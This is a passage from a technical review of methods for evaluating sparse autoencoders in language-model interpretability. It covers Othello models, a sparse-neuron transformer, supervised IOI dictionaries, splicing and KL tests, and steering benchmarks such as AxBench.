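An accurate probe also does not guarantee that a model treats the board as a single consistent variable. Li and colleagues trained a second version of OthelloGPT on championship games, and their nonlinear probes read the board state from its activations with about 91% accuracy. Cao and colleagues describe later work by Vafa and co-workers in which a model trained on such games accepted a next move after one opening sequence but rejected the same move after another sequence that led to the same board.

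A high board score is therefore better evidence than a low one. If a latent detects a property almost perfectly, and does not do so in an untrained model, the SAE has found something the model learned. If no latent detects the property, the SAE may have missed a feature, or the model may represent the game using other properties.

### A transformer built from sparse neurons

In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a language model on ordinary text rather than on a task with known variables. They restricted its MLP layers so that each output has a known decomposition.

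An MLP neuron i has two vectors. Its key kᵢ determines which inputs activate it, and its value vᵢ is what it adds to the residual stream when active. In the Sparse Transformer, each MLP layer computes

aᵢ = ReLU(kᵢ · x)

for all N neurons, keeps the K largest of these numbers and sets the rest to zero. The output is then

y = sum of aᵢvᵢ over the K active neurons.

This is the equation that an SAE assumes, with the neurons' value vectors as the true directions. Training determines those vectors, but anyone can read them from the finished model's weights.

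Korznikov and colleagues trained 35 models on TinyStories, a collection of short children's stories that GPT-4 wrote. Each model has five layers and a 256-dimensional residual stream. Their main model has 8,192 neurons per layer, of which 8 are active on each token. To test whether these neurons have recognisable meanings, they gave GPT-4o-mini the passages that activated a neuron most strongly. GPT-4o-mini wrote a description of the neuron, then used it to guess which of 20 other passages also activated the neuron. The score is its average accuracy over 100 neurons, and random guessing would score 0.5.

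| Model | Neurons per layer | Automated interpretability score |
|---|---|---|
| Dense, narrow | 256 | 0.565 |
| Dense, same loss as the sparse model | 1,024 | 0.605 |
| Dense, same width as the sparse model | 8,192 | 0.667 |
| Sparse, 8 neurons active | 8,192 | 0.866 |

Most of the improvement comes from limiting how many neurons can be active. Extra width accounts for only a small part, since the dense model with equally many neurons scored 0.667.

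The neurons also affect what the model predicts. After "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model gave "eat" a probability of 0.98. Setting 11 particular neurons to zero cut this to about a fifth, while removing 11 random neurons left it almost unchanged. For 15 of 16 prompts, keeping 50 or fewer MLP neurons and setting the rest to zero preserved at least 95% of the original probability. But the neurons in such a set are not always necessary for the prediction. For one prompt, three neurons were enough to predict "mirror", but removing them left about 90% of the original probability.

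### SAEs against transcoders

Because the value vectors were known, Korznikov and colleagues could test how well other methods recover them. They trained an SAE and a transcoder on the third of the five MLP layers. Both had 8,192 latents with 8 active, matching the layer. The SAE took the MLP's output y as input, and the transcoder took the MLP's input x.

The transcoder recovered the value vectors better than the SAE as measured by MMCS, the average closest-match cosine used in the synthetic experiments. It scored 0.709 and the SAE scored 0.465. The transcoder also had a lower squared error, 0.010 of the output's total compared with 0.038 for the SAE.

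Korznikov and colleagues do not report a chance level. For 8,192 random directions in 256 dimensions it would be about 0.24, so the SAE is above chance but far from recovering the layer. The real chance level is probably higher, because the true and learned vectors are both likely to lie closer to the directions in which the outputs vary most.

The result did not depend on the two methods' exact settings:

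| Method of enforcing sparsity | Transcoder | SAE |
|---|---|---|
| TopK, 4 active | 0.661 | 0.378 |
| TopK, 16 active | 0.720 | 0.469 |
| BatchTopK, 8 active on average | 0.701 | 0.411 |
| Matryoshka, 8 active on average | 0.559 | 0.365 |

The SAE fails even though its main assumption is true here. Every output is a sum of at most 8 of 8,192 fixed vectors, and an SAE with the right number of latents could contain exactly those vectors. But the codes may be hard to find. For a dictionary of this size, the coherence bound from the theory of sparse codes guarantees a unique code for at most 8 active vectors, and only if the vectors are spread as evenly as possible, which a trained network's value vectors are unlikely to be. The layer also has 32 neurons per dimension, the same ratio as in the synthetic data on which most types of SAE recovered almost nothing.

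Korznikov and colleagues attribute the transcoder's advantage to its objective. An SAE can reconstruct outputs using directions that are geometrically convenient but play no part in the computation, whereas a transcoder has to imitate the layer's behaviour. They add that the transcoder is harder to optimise because it is not given its target as input.

A simpler explanation, however, is that the transcoder has better information about which neurons are active, even though it may need to learn more. It receives x, from which it can determine the active neurons by computing one dot product per neuron and comparing the results. The SAE receives only the sum of the active neurons' vectors and must infer which 8 of the 8,192 neurons contributed to it. The transcoder also has almost the same form as the layer it is copying, so with 8 active latents it could reproduce the layer perfectly by learning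 the same weights. The other settings in the table remove the exact match but keep the general form, in which each latent applies a single dot product to the input.

The comparison is good evidence that a transcoder is the better tool for recovering the neurons of a sparse MLP. It is weaker evidence about an ordinary MLP, whose features may not each have a single key and value. It does not apply to SAEs trained on the residual stream, to which attention and earlier layers also contribute.

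Matryoshka SAEs came last here, although Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found them best at recovering planted features. One possible reason is that the Sparse Transformer's neurons show absorption. A network that can use only 8 neurons per layer would save one by representing a dog with a single neuron instead of separate "animal" and "dog" neurons. Matryoshka SAEs resist absorption, so they would score worse against such neurons. Nobody has tested this explanation, but a reference model with enforced sparsity may have some of the same distortions as the dictionaries it is supposed to check.

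### Compressing the sparse layer

The Sparse Transformer can also be used to observe neurons becoming polysemantic. Korznikov and colleagues trained a student network, an ordinary dense MLP with 1,024 neurons, to imitate the same MLP layer. The student had an eighth as many neurons as the original layer and no limit on how many could be active. Its squared error was 0.078 of the output's total.

They measured each student neuron's average activity when a given sparse neuron was active. For each sparse neuron, about 20 student neurons accounted for 80% of this activity. For each student neuron, about 150 sparse neurons accounted for 80%. One student neuron combined four sparse neurons with no evident connection, including one that promotes words for parts of the body and another that promotes expressions of time.

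The difference between 20 and 150 follows mostly from the number of neurons in each model. If each of the 8,192 sparse neurons is spread over 20 of the 1,024 student neurons, each student neuron must take part in 160 sparse neurons on average. The concentration of each sparse neuron on so few student neurons is more informative, because it did not occur in a random comparison. The student's weights are consistent with this finding. Korznikov and colleagues averaged the sparse neurons' value vectors, weighted by how much each contributed to a given student neuron, and compared the result with that student neuron's own value vector. The cosine similarity was about 0.60, compared with 0.15 when they shuffled the assignments.

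This supports the idea that a dense neuron can be a compressed mixture of several sparser features. It doesn't show that polysemantic neurons in ordinary language models arise this way, because the student was trained to imitate a sparse layer, whereas an ordinary model learns directly from text. The two networks could still provide a more demanding test of SAEs and transcoders, because the dense student has real polysemantic neurons. Researchers could train these methods on the student and score them against the sparse neurons it was trained to imitate.

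### How far the neurons are ground truth

Korznikov and colleagues say that their model provides both structural ground truth, because each MLP output is a sum of known vectors, and semantic ground truth, because the neurons have meanings that people can recognise.

The structural claim is true by construction, but only for the MLP layers. Attention has no such restriction, and the residual stream combines the outputs of both. Nor does the claim imply that the neurons are the model's features, because the limit of 8 active neurons forces the output into this form whether or not it suits the text. If the model needs to represent ten separate properties of a passage at once, some neurons must represent combinations of them, as latents do in an SAE whose L0 is too low.

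The semantic claim depends on the same kind of evidence that researchers use for SAE latents. The score of 0.866 comes from 100 of the model's 40,960 neurons and means that the descriptions led to a wrong guess about one time in seven. Korznikov and colleagues also examined 20 neurons by hand and found a specific concept for each. One of them is most active on the colon or dash that introduces something surprising, as in "they saw something beautiful: a rainbow". This description fits the neuron's strongest activations much better than its weak ones, because at about a tenth of its maximum strength the neuron is also active on words like "that" and "it" in sentences where no surprise follows.

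Size is another limitation. A five-layer model trained on children's stories has neurons for loud noises, dizziness and the moral at the end of a story, but Korznikov and colleagues acknowledge that it is too small for abstract reasoning or much knowledge of the world. They estimate that a sparse model can compensate for a drop from 64 to 8 active neurons by being about 2.3 times as wide. This gives some hope for larger versions, but the estimate comes entirely from small models.

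Like the data in SynthSAEBench, the model has the structure that SAEs and transcoders are designed to find, so the SAE's failure is more informative than a success would have been.

### Compiled programs and hidden states

Researchers can be certain what a variable means if they write it into the model themselves. Tracr, a compiler that Lindner and colleagues released in 2023, translates short programs into transformer weights. If the program counts how often a letter has appeared, researchers know exactly where that count is in the activations. But a compiled model normally has separate coordinates for each variable, without superposition. Those coordinates are already the right feature basis, so an SAE has little to recover unless the experimenter compresses the activations first.

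InterpBench, a 2024 collection of small transformers, uses a process closer to ordinary training. Its models learn their weights by gradient descent, with an added objective that makes chosen components correspond to a program's variables. The collection is therefore useful for testing whether a method finds the right components, but less useful for testing feature directions, because the objective does not specify the direction within a component.

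Formal processes provide another kind of known variable. In a hidden Markov process, an unseen state changes at random and each state produces symbols with fixed probabilities. The best possible predictor has to keep track of how probable each hidden state is, given the symbols so far. Bayes' rule gives these probabilities exactly:

new probabilities ∝ old probabilities × T(symbol)

Here T(symbol) is a matrix of the chances of moving from each state to each other state while producing that symbol. Cao and colleagues cite work showing that transformers trained on such a process represent these probabilities linearly in the residual stream.

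With three hidden states, the probabilities form a point inside a triangle, so the true variable has two dimensions and takes many intermediate values. Scoring an SAE on it is as hard as scoring one on the circle of weekdays, except that here the experimenter can calculate where every point should be.

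## Supervised features as a reference on a task that is understood

Board-game models and sparse transformers have partly known variables, but they aren't ordinary language models. In an ordinary model, researchers can choose a narrow task and work out how the model performs it. They can then label each prompt with the variables the model seems to use, compute a direction for each value of each variable, and compare SAEs with the resulting supervised dictionary. Makelov, Lange and Nanda introduced this approach in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2024). They published a revised version under the same title in 2025, in which some SAEs did much better.

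### Two names and their order

The task is indirect object identification (IOI). After "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", a model should predict "Mary". Three attributes describe such a prompt: the indirect object (Mary), the subject (John, the repeated name) and the position (which of the two names comes first).

Makelov and colleagues chose these attributes because Wang and colleagues had already traced how GPT-2 Small performs the task. Their account involves 26 attention heads, which move information between tokens. Some heads detect the repeated name, and others send its identity and position to the end of the prompt, where "name mover" heads use this information to ignore the repeated name and copy the other one to the output. On the test prompts, GPT-2 Small predicts the correct name about 91% of the time. The logit difference, which is the gap between the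 model's raw output scores for the two names, is a more sensitive measure and averages about 3.3.

For each head, Makelov and colleagues assumed that

activation ≈ overall average + u(indirect object) + u(subject) + u(position)

The vector for "the indirect object is Mary" is the average activation over prompts with that property minus the average over all 20,000 prompts. The dictionary has one such vector for each value of each attribute, and exactly three are active on any prompt, always at strength 1.

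Averaging works because the three attributes vary independently. Prompts with Mary as the indirect object contain the same mixture of subjects and positions as the full set, so subtracting the overall average removes the contributions of subject and position. If Mary came first in 80% of these prompts instead of half, her vector would also contain 0.6 times the vector for "first". For correlated attributes, Makelov and colleagues recommend fitting all the vectors together with least-squares regression. They also prove that if no linear probe can predict an attribute from the activations, its averaged vectors shrink to zero as the number of prompts grows.

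### Three tests

The tests ask whether a dictionary approximates the activations, whether it gives control over the output and whether its parts are interpretable.

Makelov and colleagues tested approximation by replacing the activations of a group of heads with their reconstructions and measuring how much of the logit difference remained. They also removed the reconstruction, leaving only the average activation plus the reconstruction error. If the reconstruction contains everything the task needs, this should reduce the logit difference as much as using the average alone.

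**Control.** To change the indirect object from Mary to Mike, they subtracted Mary's vector from the activation and added Mike's. They compared the model's prediction after this edit with its prediction when they inserted the actual activation from a prompt about Mike. Edit accuracy is the share of prompts on which the two predictions agree. The supervised dictionary scored above 80% for edits to the indirect object and position. Edits to the subject were less informative, because the predictions often agreed even without an edit.

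Makelov and colleagues score a latent's interpretability by its best F1 score as a detector of an attribute value or a simple combination, such as "Mary is the indirect object and comes first". The supervised vectors pass this test automatically because each one comes from a label, so the researchers also tested whether these vectors explain the model's attention. An attention score is a dot product between two activations, a query and a key, so it splits into dot products between pairs of supervised vectors. Most pairs contributed almost nothing, and those that mattered largely matched the account by Wang and co-workers. One new finding was that the indirect object's own vectors reduced attention to it in one name mover head, so this head had to distinguish the names by position alone.

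### Comparing without requiring a match

An SAE could be useful for the task without having a latent for "the indirect object is Mary". For example, it might have several latents for Mary that are active in different contexts. Makelov and colleagues therefore let the edit use different latents for each prompt, chosen without interpreting them. A greedy search removes latents active on the original activation and adds latents active on the target activation, which comes from the changed prompt. The search changes at most k latents to bring the edited activation as close as possible to the target.

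This flexibility could let an SAE pass by replacing the whole activation. For example, an SAE with a separate latent for every combination of two names and a position could make any edit by exchanging one latent for another. To detect this, Makelov and colleagues calculate how much of the reconstruction an edit removes. With zᵢ as a latent's strength, dᵢ as its direction and c as the SAE's constant, the latent's weight is

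zᵢdᵢ · (x̂ − c) / ‖x̂ − c‖²

The weights add up to 1. If an activation has three perpendicular contributions and one is twice as long as each of the others, their weights are 4/6, 1/6 and 1/6. A good edit has high accuracy without removing much more weight than the supervised edit does.

The test still favours some dictionaries over others. Here are three that could describe the task with 100 names:

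| Dictionary | Members | Active on each prompt | Share replaced when position changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names and position separate | 202 | 3 | Only the position vector |
| Each name joined to its position | 400 | 2 | Everything |
| One member per full combination | 19,800 | 1 | Everything |

Makelov and colleagues tried the second design and found that it produced almost the same reconstructions as the first. The control test would still score it lower, because changing the position requires replacing both active members. The test therefore requires an SAE to let the attributes be changed separately, but not to learn the reference directions. Requiring separate changes is reasonable if the goal is to control the model, but less clearly so if the goal is to describe it correctly.

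### How the SAEs compared

The 2024 preprint tested only ReLU SAEs. The SAEs trained on task prompts reconstructed the activations reasonably well, mostly preserving over 80% of the logit difference relative to replacing activations with their average, but they gave much less control than the supervised dictionary. SAEs trained on web text did worse on both reconstruction and control, and edits often needed to change 32 or more latents to have a clear effect. Most of these SAEs had an L0 between 2 and 12 on web text, so changing 32 latents probably meant replacing nearly all the active ones.

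Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) reached a more favourable verdict in a follow-up a month later, *SAEs Discover Meaningful Features in the IOI Task*, after improving the training and selecting SAEs more carefully. For each location in the model, they compared 56 versions of an SAE, taken at 14 points in training with each of four sparsity penalties, and kept the one whose edits came closest to the target activations. They also tried TopK SAEs and gated SAEs; the latter determine separately whether a latent is active and how strongly. The 2025 version includes these newer types, and its main comparison allows each edit to remove one latent and add one, as a supervised edit does.

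| Dictionary | Trained on | Control over GPT-2 Small |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised | Task prompts | Above 80% edit accuracy for indirect object and position |
| TopK SAE, 3 active latents | Task prompts | Close to supervised |
| Gated SAE | Task prompts | Close to supervised, usually behind TopK |
| ReLU SAE | Task prompts | Markedly worse than supervised |
| ReLU SAE | Web text | Worse still |
| ReLU SAE with fixed random directions | Task prompts | About the same as web text |

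In a related workshop paper, *Sparse Autoencoders Match Supervised Features for Model Steering on the IOI Task*, Makelov (2024) likewise concludes that edits made with TopK SAEs can be almost as good as those made with supervised features.

The good results for TopK and gated SAEs come from favourable conditions. The SAEs were trained only on IOI prompts, which vary in little besides the attributes being tested. The follow-up selected SAEs by the distance between edited and target activations, which requires pairs of prompts that differ in a known attribute. Setting TopK to three active latents also relied on the finding that three attributes matter. A researcher studying an unfamiliar behaviour would have none of this information. The SAE edits also had the advantage of using the target activation to choose latents for each prompt, whereas the supervised edit applied the same vectors every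 time. When Makelov and colleagues instead chose latents by their F1 scores for the relevant names or positions, performance fell. The results show that SAEs can learn useful directions for this task, but not that an SAE trained on general text will contain them.

Two smaller experiments in the 2025 version fit this interpretation. In one, GPT-2 Small had to complete sentences like "The war lasted from the year 1711 to the year 17" with a later year. Exchanging as few as two latents of a task-trained ReLU SAE produced the target prediction 90% of the time, compared with 38% without an edit. The other experiment used a 33-million-parameter model and TopK SAEs, all trained on the same children's stories. The prompts named an animal and a sport that a child loved. Supervised vectors changed the animal with 73% accuracy, compared with 77% for inserting the actual activation. Changing up to eight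 SAE latents had less effect than the supervised vectors.

In the follow-up, gated SAEs gave better control than ReLU SAEs even though their directions were somewhat less similar to the supervised vectors. Ranking the two types only by cosine similarity to those vectors would therefore have put them in the wrong order for control.

### What the reference exposed

Many latents had F1 scores above 0.8, which guarantees that both precision and recall are at least two-thirds. Makelov and colleagues also used the labels to look for attributes that the SAEs had missed. The queries of one name mover head contain both names, and removing either one changes the logit difference by about 0.5. The researchers trained SAEs of various sizes and sparsity penalties on these queries, then counted the names for which some latent had an F1 score of at least 0.5. The best SAE had such latents for 85% of indirect-object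 names but only 10% of subject names.

The supervised vectors for indirect objects were slightly longer than those for subjects. When Makelov and colleagues subtracted part of the indirect-object vectors from the activations, SAEs found more of the subjects. A squared-error loss favors features that contribute a lot to the activation's size, even if smaller ones affect the output just as much.

Position had the opposite problem. It has only two values, but SAEs often split it into ten or more latents that had no clear meaning and were each active on a small set of prompts. SAEs trained with different seeds and datasets found position latents that were more similar than expected by chance, so the split was not just random. Makelov and colleagues reproduced the effect with toy activations drawn from two round clusters. An SAE with enough latents had a lower loss than one with a single latent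 per cluster, so better training would not necessarily remove the extra latents.

### Other ways to label the same prompts

Makelov and colleagues also tried labelling prompts by their first, second and third names. These labels contain the same information as indirect object, subject and position, but the resulting dictionary approximated the model poorly. Predicting the indirect object requires determining whether the third name repeats the first or the second. A sum with one vector per name cannot represent this, because each vector depends on only one name. Black and white labels failed in Othello for a similar reason.

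The tests can therefore rule out a plausible description, but more than one description can pass. The dictionary that joins each name to its position also passes the approximation test. Its learned vectors are close to sums of a name part and a position part, which favours the dictionary that keeps the two separate, but only because that dictionary is simpler. It needs fewer vectors, and both reconstruct the activations almost equally well. Successful control shows that changing a vector has the intended effect, but it does not establish that the description is correct. The edit may work for other reasons, and the edited activations may be unlike any that the model normally produces.

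As in the Othello tests, a latent for an unlabelled variable would earn little credit, because the edits change only the names or the position. The supervised edits do not reproduce the target predictions perfectly, so the three attributes may leave something out.

### Finding the locations automatically

Few language-model tasks have been studied as closely as IOI, and analyzing a new one could take months. Venhoff, Calinescu and colleagues (2024) automate part of that work in *SAGE*. They start with pairs of prompts that differ in one attribute. For every connection from one attention head to a later one, they use gradients to estimate how much the logit difference would change if that connection carried the activation from the other prompt. They average the estimates over 250 pairs and keep the connections with the largest effects. They then remove groups of these connections to check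 that the effects are real, and compute supervised vectors at the connections from 10,000 prompts. Unlike Makelov and colleagues, they fit each vector's strength separately on every prompt.

Testing SAEs at these locations would normally require a separate SAE for each head. Venhoff and colleagues instead use published SAEs trained on the residual stream, to which every head adds its output. They take the latents active in the residual stream, keep those that align best with the head's output, and refit their strengths by least squares to reconstruct that output.

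On IOI in GPT-2 Small, the supervised dictionary scored above 0.95 on both approximation measures and above 90% on edits. SAEs with about 32,000 and 128,000 latents did worse, and even 16 changes usually failed to edit the subject or the order of the names. Venhoff and colleagues then tested an induction task, in which the model continues a pattern of names from earlier in the prompt. With the supervised dictionaries, over 80% of edits succeeded in Pythia 70M, GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B. In Gemma, 40% to 50% of edits succeeded using 16 changes with SAEs of 16,000 and 65,000 latents. With two changes, edits succeeded on 25% of prompts for the larger SAE and about 5% for the smaller one.

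The low SAE scores are hard to interpret because they depend on the conversion from the residual stream to a single head. A residual-stream latent may represent something that several heads produce together, so there may be no set of these latents that reconstructs one head's share. The test also refits the latents' strengths rather than using those the SAE computes. However, Makelov and colleagues found similarly poor control with web-text SAEs they trained directly on the heads, so the conversion is probably not the whole explanation.

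*SAGE* automates the search for locations, but someone still has to write the prompts and choose the attributes that matter, such as the two names and their order. Both of its tasks also use fixed templates, where choosing the attributes is unusually easy.

### Words in syntactic positions

A more recent approach takes its reference concepts from grammar. In *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, Zhang and McCoy (2026) generated sentences of the form "the actor will see the chef" from 77 occupations and five verbs. Each reference concept is a word in a syntactic position, such as "actor as subject". There are 159 concepts, and each sentence contains three of them. They used sentence representations from six models to train an ordinary top-k SAE and a second type with an additional loss that aligned its latents with the reference concepts.

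They measured feature quality as the probability that a concept's latent is more active on a sentence containing the concept than on one without it. An unrelated latent would score about 50%.

| Model | Explained variance, top-k | Explained variance, supervised | Quality, top-k | Quality, supervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT | 0.980 | 0.968 | 72.52% | 99.99% |
| EmbeddingGemma | 0.989 | 0.987 | 92.63% | 97.26% |
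| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 0.979 | 0.965 | 80.84% | 99.40% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.971 | 0.998 | 94.11% | 99.78% |
| OLMo2-13B | 0.984 | 0.989 | 93.97% | 99.85% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.990 | 0.991 | 97.94% | 99.45% |

The first three models produce embeddings, which summarise a whole text in one vector, and the last three are language models that generate text. The supervised SAEs reconstructed the activations about as well as the top-k SAEs, so aligning latents with the concepts reduced accuracy only slightly. The gap in quality is largest for ModernBERT, even though its top-k SAE explained 98% of the variance.

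A quality score of 94% still leaves many false positives. On average, about 6% of sentences without the concept activate the latent more strongly than a random sentence with it. If all occupations are equally common, sentences without "actor" as subject outnumber those with it by 76 to 1, so there are more than four false positives for each sentence with the concept. Zhang and McCoy do not treat the lower top-k scores as a failure, because the training of those SAEs did not specify which concepts to find.

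Their main argument is that models build these concepts from smaller parts. They propose that the vector for "actor as subject" is a product of a vector for the word, the filler, and a vector for the position, the role:

sentence ≈ W(f_actor ⊗ r_subject + f_see ⊗ r_verb + f_chef ⊗ r_object) + b

Here ⊗ multiplies every entry of one vector by every entry of the other, and the matrix W maps the result into the model's activation space. Zhang and McCoy constructed SAEs from the fitted vectors, without training them as SAEs, and obtained quality scores from 94.9% to 99.98%. In an exploratory experiment, the formula also predicted representations of word-position pairs that they had left out of the fitting. A dictionary with a separate direction for each pair could not do this because it would have no directions for the omitted pairs.

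If this account is right, the 159 reference concepts are correct labels but not the simplest units. An ordinary SAE could not use the simpler units, because it only adds directions. Adding separate directions for "actor", "chef", "subject" and "object" would give the same total whether the actor saw the chef or the chef saw the actor. The evidence is weaker for language models than for embedding models, since the formula explained over 90% of the variance in all three embedding models but is reported only to exceed 60% in the language models.

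## Testing features by intervening on the model

A dictionary can match a researcher's labels and still leave out information the model uses. To check for this, researchers can put the dictionary's output back into the model and see whether the model's predictions change. They can then make more selective changes, such as removing one latent, strengthening another or altering a single fact. These tests compare the model's behaviour before and after a change, so they don't need a list of true features.

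### Splicing in the reconstruction

The least demanding test is splicing, which means replacing an activation x with its reconstruction x̂ and letting the later layers run as usual. Researchers usually measure the damage by cross-entropy loss, which is the average of −log p over all tokens, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A poor reconstruction raises this loss. Karvonen and colleagues convert the rise into a score from 0 to 1, often called loss recovered:

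loss recovered = (H₀ − H_spliced) / (H₀ − H_original)

Here H₀ is the loss when zeros replace the activation. The score is 1 minus the ratio of the rise in loss from splicing to the rise from zeroing, so it depends heavily on how much zeroing raises the loss.

Suppose an SAE on GPT-2 small's residual stream raises the loss by 0.145, from 3.139 to 3.284. Zeroing the residual stream removes everything the earlier layers have computed, so H₀ might be about 10.8, the loss from guessing evenly among GPT-2's 50,257 tokens. The SAE then recovers 98% of the loss. Suppose a different SAE reconstructs the output of one MLP and also raises the loss by 0.145. If zeroing that MLP's output raises the loss by only 0.2, this SAE recovers 28%. Both SAEs harm the model's predictions equally despite their different scores, lowering the geometric mean probability of the correct token by about 13%.

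In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao and colleagues (2024) replaced a model's activations with an SAE's reconstruction of them and compared the result with weaker models. When they did this to GPT-4 with an SAE of 16 million latents, the loss matched that of a model trained with about 10% of GPT-4's computation. By this measure, a reconstruction that recovers nearly all of the loss can still make the model much less capable.

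Average loss can also hide changes that cancel out. If the original model gives the correct token a probability of 0.4 in one place and 0.2 in another, and the spliced model gives 0.2 and 0.4, the average loss is the same although both predictions have changed. Researchers therefore also use the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the original probabilities p with the spliced probabilities q for every possible next token:

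KL = sum of p log(p/q)

The KL divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and positive otherwise, so changes at different tokens cannot cancel.

Splicing an SAE into the model replaces an activation x with its reconstruction x̂ and discards the error e = x − x̂. When this error is small, the KL divergence between the original and spliced models' outputs is approximately ½eᵀFe, where the matrix F describes how strongly the output responds to changes in each direction. SAE training minimises eᵀe, which weights all directions equally. Two SAEs with the same explained variance can therefore change the model's output by very different amounts.

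SAE reconstruction errors seem to contain information that the model uses. In *SAE reconstruction errors are (empirically) pathological*, Gurnee (2024) found that SAE reconstructions in GPT-2 small changed the model's predictions considerably more than random points at the same distance from the original activation. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) cite work by Marks and co-workers in which a significant part of some causal effects passed through the reconstruction errors instead of the latents. An account of the model's behaviour based only on the latents would miss that part.

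### Training on the model's output

Braun and colleagues tried to solve this problem by training SAEs to preserve the model's predictions. Their end-to-end SAE feeds its reconstruction into the model's remaining layers, while the model's weights stay fixed. The loss is the KL divergence between the model's original predictions and those it makes from the reconstruction, plus a sparsity penalty. This loss doesn't require the reconstruction to resemble the original activation.

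The researchers saw a risk in this freedom, because the SAE might produce the right predictions by making later layers compute them in a different way. They therefore trained another version that also minimised the squared error in the activations of all later layers. They compared both versions with an ordinary SAE on the residual stream entering layer 6 of GPT-2 small. All three dictionaries began with 46,080 latents, and Braun and colleagues chose versions that damaged the predictions by similar amounts:

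| Training objective | L0 | Latents still in use | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruct the activation | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| Match the predictions | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| Match the predictions and later activations | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

The ordinary SAE needed about twice as many active latents as the others. Braun and colleagues conclude that it uses some of its latents for patterns in the data that have little effect on the model's predictions. They found no loss of interpretability in the version that also matched later activations, although training end-to-end SAEs took 2 to 3.5 times as long.

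The SAE trained only on predictions had much larger errors in the activations of every later layer. Its features also changed considerably when Braun and colleagues retrained it from a different random start, while those of the other two SAEs were fairly stable. Many dictionaries can apparently produce nearly the same predictions, so matching the output does not determine the features any more than accurate reconstruction does. Matching later activations narrowed the choice in this experiment, though stable features can still be the wrong ones.

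Training on predictions also makes splicing less useful as a test, because a low KL divergence then shows mainly that training succeeded. Braun and colleagues reply that researchers should prefer explanations that account for more of the model's performance, and therefore optimise for this directly. That is a reasonable goal, but researchers would still need a different test to learn whether the SAE reaches the right predictions in the same way as the model.

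### Removing and strengthening single latents

Splicing tests a whole dictionary at once. To test one latent, researchers usually change its strength from z to a chosen value α, decode the result and add back the reconstruction error. Everything except the edited latent cancels, which leaves

x′ = x + (α − z)d

where d is the latent's direction. Setting α to zero is called ablation, and setting it to a high value is a form of steering. The edit therefore tests only one direction, and a latent can pass even if it belongs to a dictionary that reconstructs activations badly.

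If ablating a latent changes a prediction, the model was using something along that direction on that input. If the prediction doesn't change, we can conclude less, because another latent may carry the same information, as other neurons apparently did for "mirror" in the Sparse Transformer.

Steering can show that strengthening a direction is enough to produce some behaviour. Templeton and colleagues accepted an interpretation of a latent only if the concept was reliably present in the text when the latent was active and changing the latent produced relevant behaviour. When they set the Golden Gate Bridge latent in Claude 3 Sonnet to ten times its maximum observed value, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. This is strong evidence that the direction is related to the bridge. But no ordinary text makes the latent that active, so the experiment does not show what the latent does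 at its usual strengths. Templeton and colleagues acknowledge that they lack rigorous methods for testing whether their features faithfully capture the model's computations.

A large enough change in almost any direction will affect the output, so either kind of edit is more informative when compared with edits along other directions. Braun and colleagues cite an experiment by Cunningham and co-workers in which a GPT-style model's predictions were more sensitive to changes along SAE directions than along principal components. This suggests that the SAE found directions of some importance, though not necessarily the right ones.

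### AxBench and the dispute over steering

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared SAEs with other ways of detecting and steering concepts. For each of two layers in the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, they took 500 concepts from automatically written descriptions of latents in the Gemma Scope SAEs. A language model wrote 144 training examples for each concept, half of them containing it.

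The detection score is the probability that a method ranks a passage with the concept above one without it, so guessing would score 0.5. For steering, the model had to answer ordinary instructions while a method pushed it towards the concept. A language model then rated each answer from 0 to 2 on three questions: whether it included the concept, whether it followed the instruction and whether it was fluent. If the ratings are a, b and c, the final score is their harmonic mean:

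3 / (1/a + 1/b + 1/c)

Ratings of 1, 2 and 2 give 1.5, and a single rating of 0 makes the whole score 0. A method therefore cannot do well by repeating the concept until the text becomes nonsense. Wu and colleagues tried 14 strengths for each concept, chose the best on half of the instructions and scored it on the other half. These are the averages over the four layers:

| Method | How it works | Detection | Steering |
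|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Adds a written instruction | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA | Fine-tunes a small set of added weights | Not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | Learns one direction for detection and steering together | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| DiffMean | Subtracts the average activation without the concept from the average with it | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE | Uses the latent whose description names the concept | 0.695 | 0.165 |
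| SAE-A | Uses the latent that best detects the concept in the training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | Learns a direction for detection only | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Prompting was by far the best way to steer, and even DiffMean, a simple supervised method that requires only two averages, did better than the SAEs. The linear probe, also a simple supervised method, steered less well than the SAE latents despite being among the best detectors. This confirms that a direction that detects a concept well can still be poor at producing it.

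The two SAE rows differ in how the latent was chosen. Choosing it by labelled examples instead of by its description raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917, so the dictionaries usually contained a good detector for the concept, but selecting by description had often picked the wrong latent. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the poor SAE results partly reflect automatic descriptions, which tend to focus on single tokens and miss more abstract concepts. However, better detection did not improve steering, so poor descriptions cannot fully explain the results unless the latent that best detects a concept is also the wrong one to steer with.

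Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, distinguish latents that respond to a concept in the input from latents that make the model produce it. To find the second kind, they multiply a latent's direction by the model's output matrix and take the 20 tokens that the direction promotes most. They then strengthen the latent on a neutral prompt, "In my experience,", and measure how much the highest-ranked of those tokens gains in probability. This gain, adjusted for the token's rank, is the output score.

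A latent in layer 8 of one Gemma model was active on the word "primary" but had an output score near zero. Steering with it had no useful effect at moderate strengths and made the model repeat "school" at high ones. A latent in layer 22 had an output score of 0.81 for words like "hair", and steering with it at a suitable strength made the model write fluent sentences about hair. Across the Gemma models, high output scores were rare in the first half of the layers and common in the last third. Few latents scored highly both for detecting a concept in the input and for producing it in the output.

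On AxBench, removing latents with low output scores improved the results for Gemma 2 9B:

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, as Wu and colleagues reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, no filter, run by Arad and colleagues | 0.293 | 0.387 |
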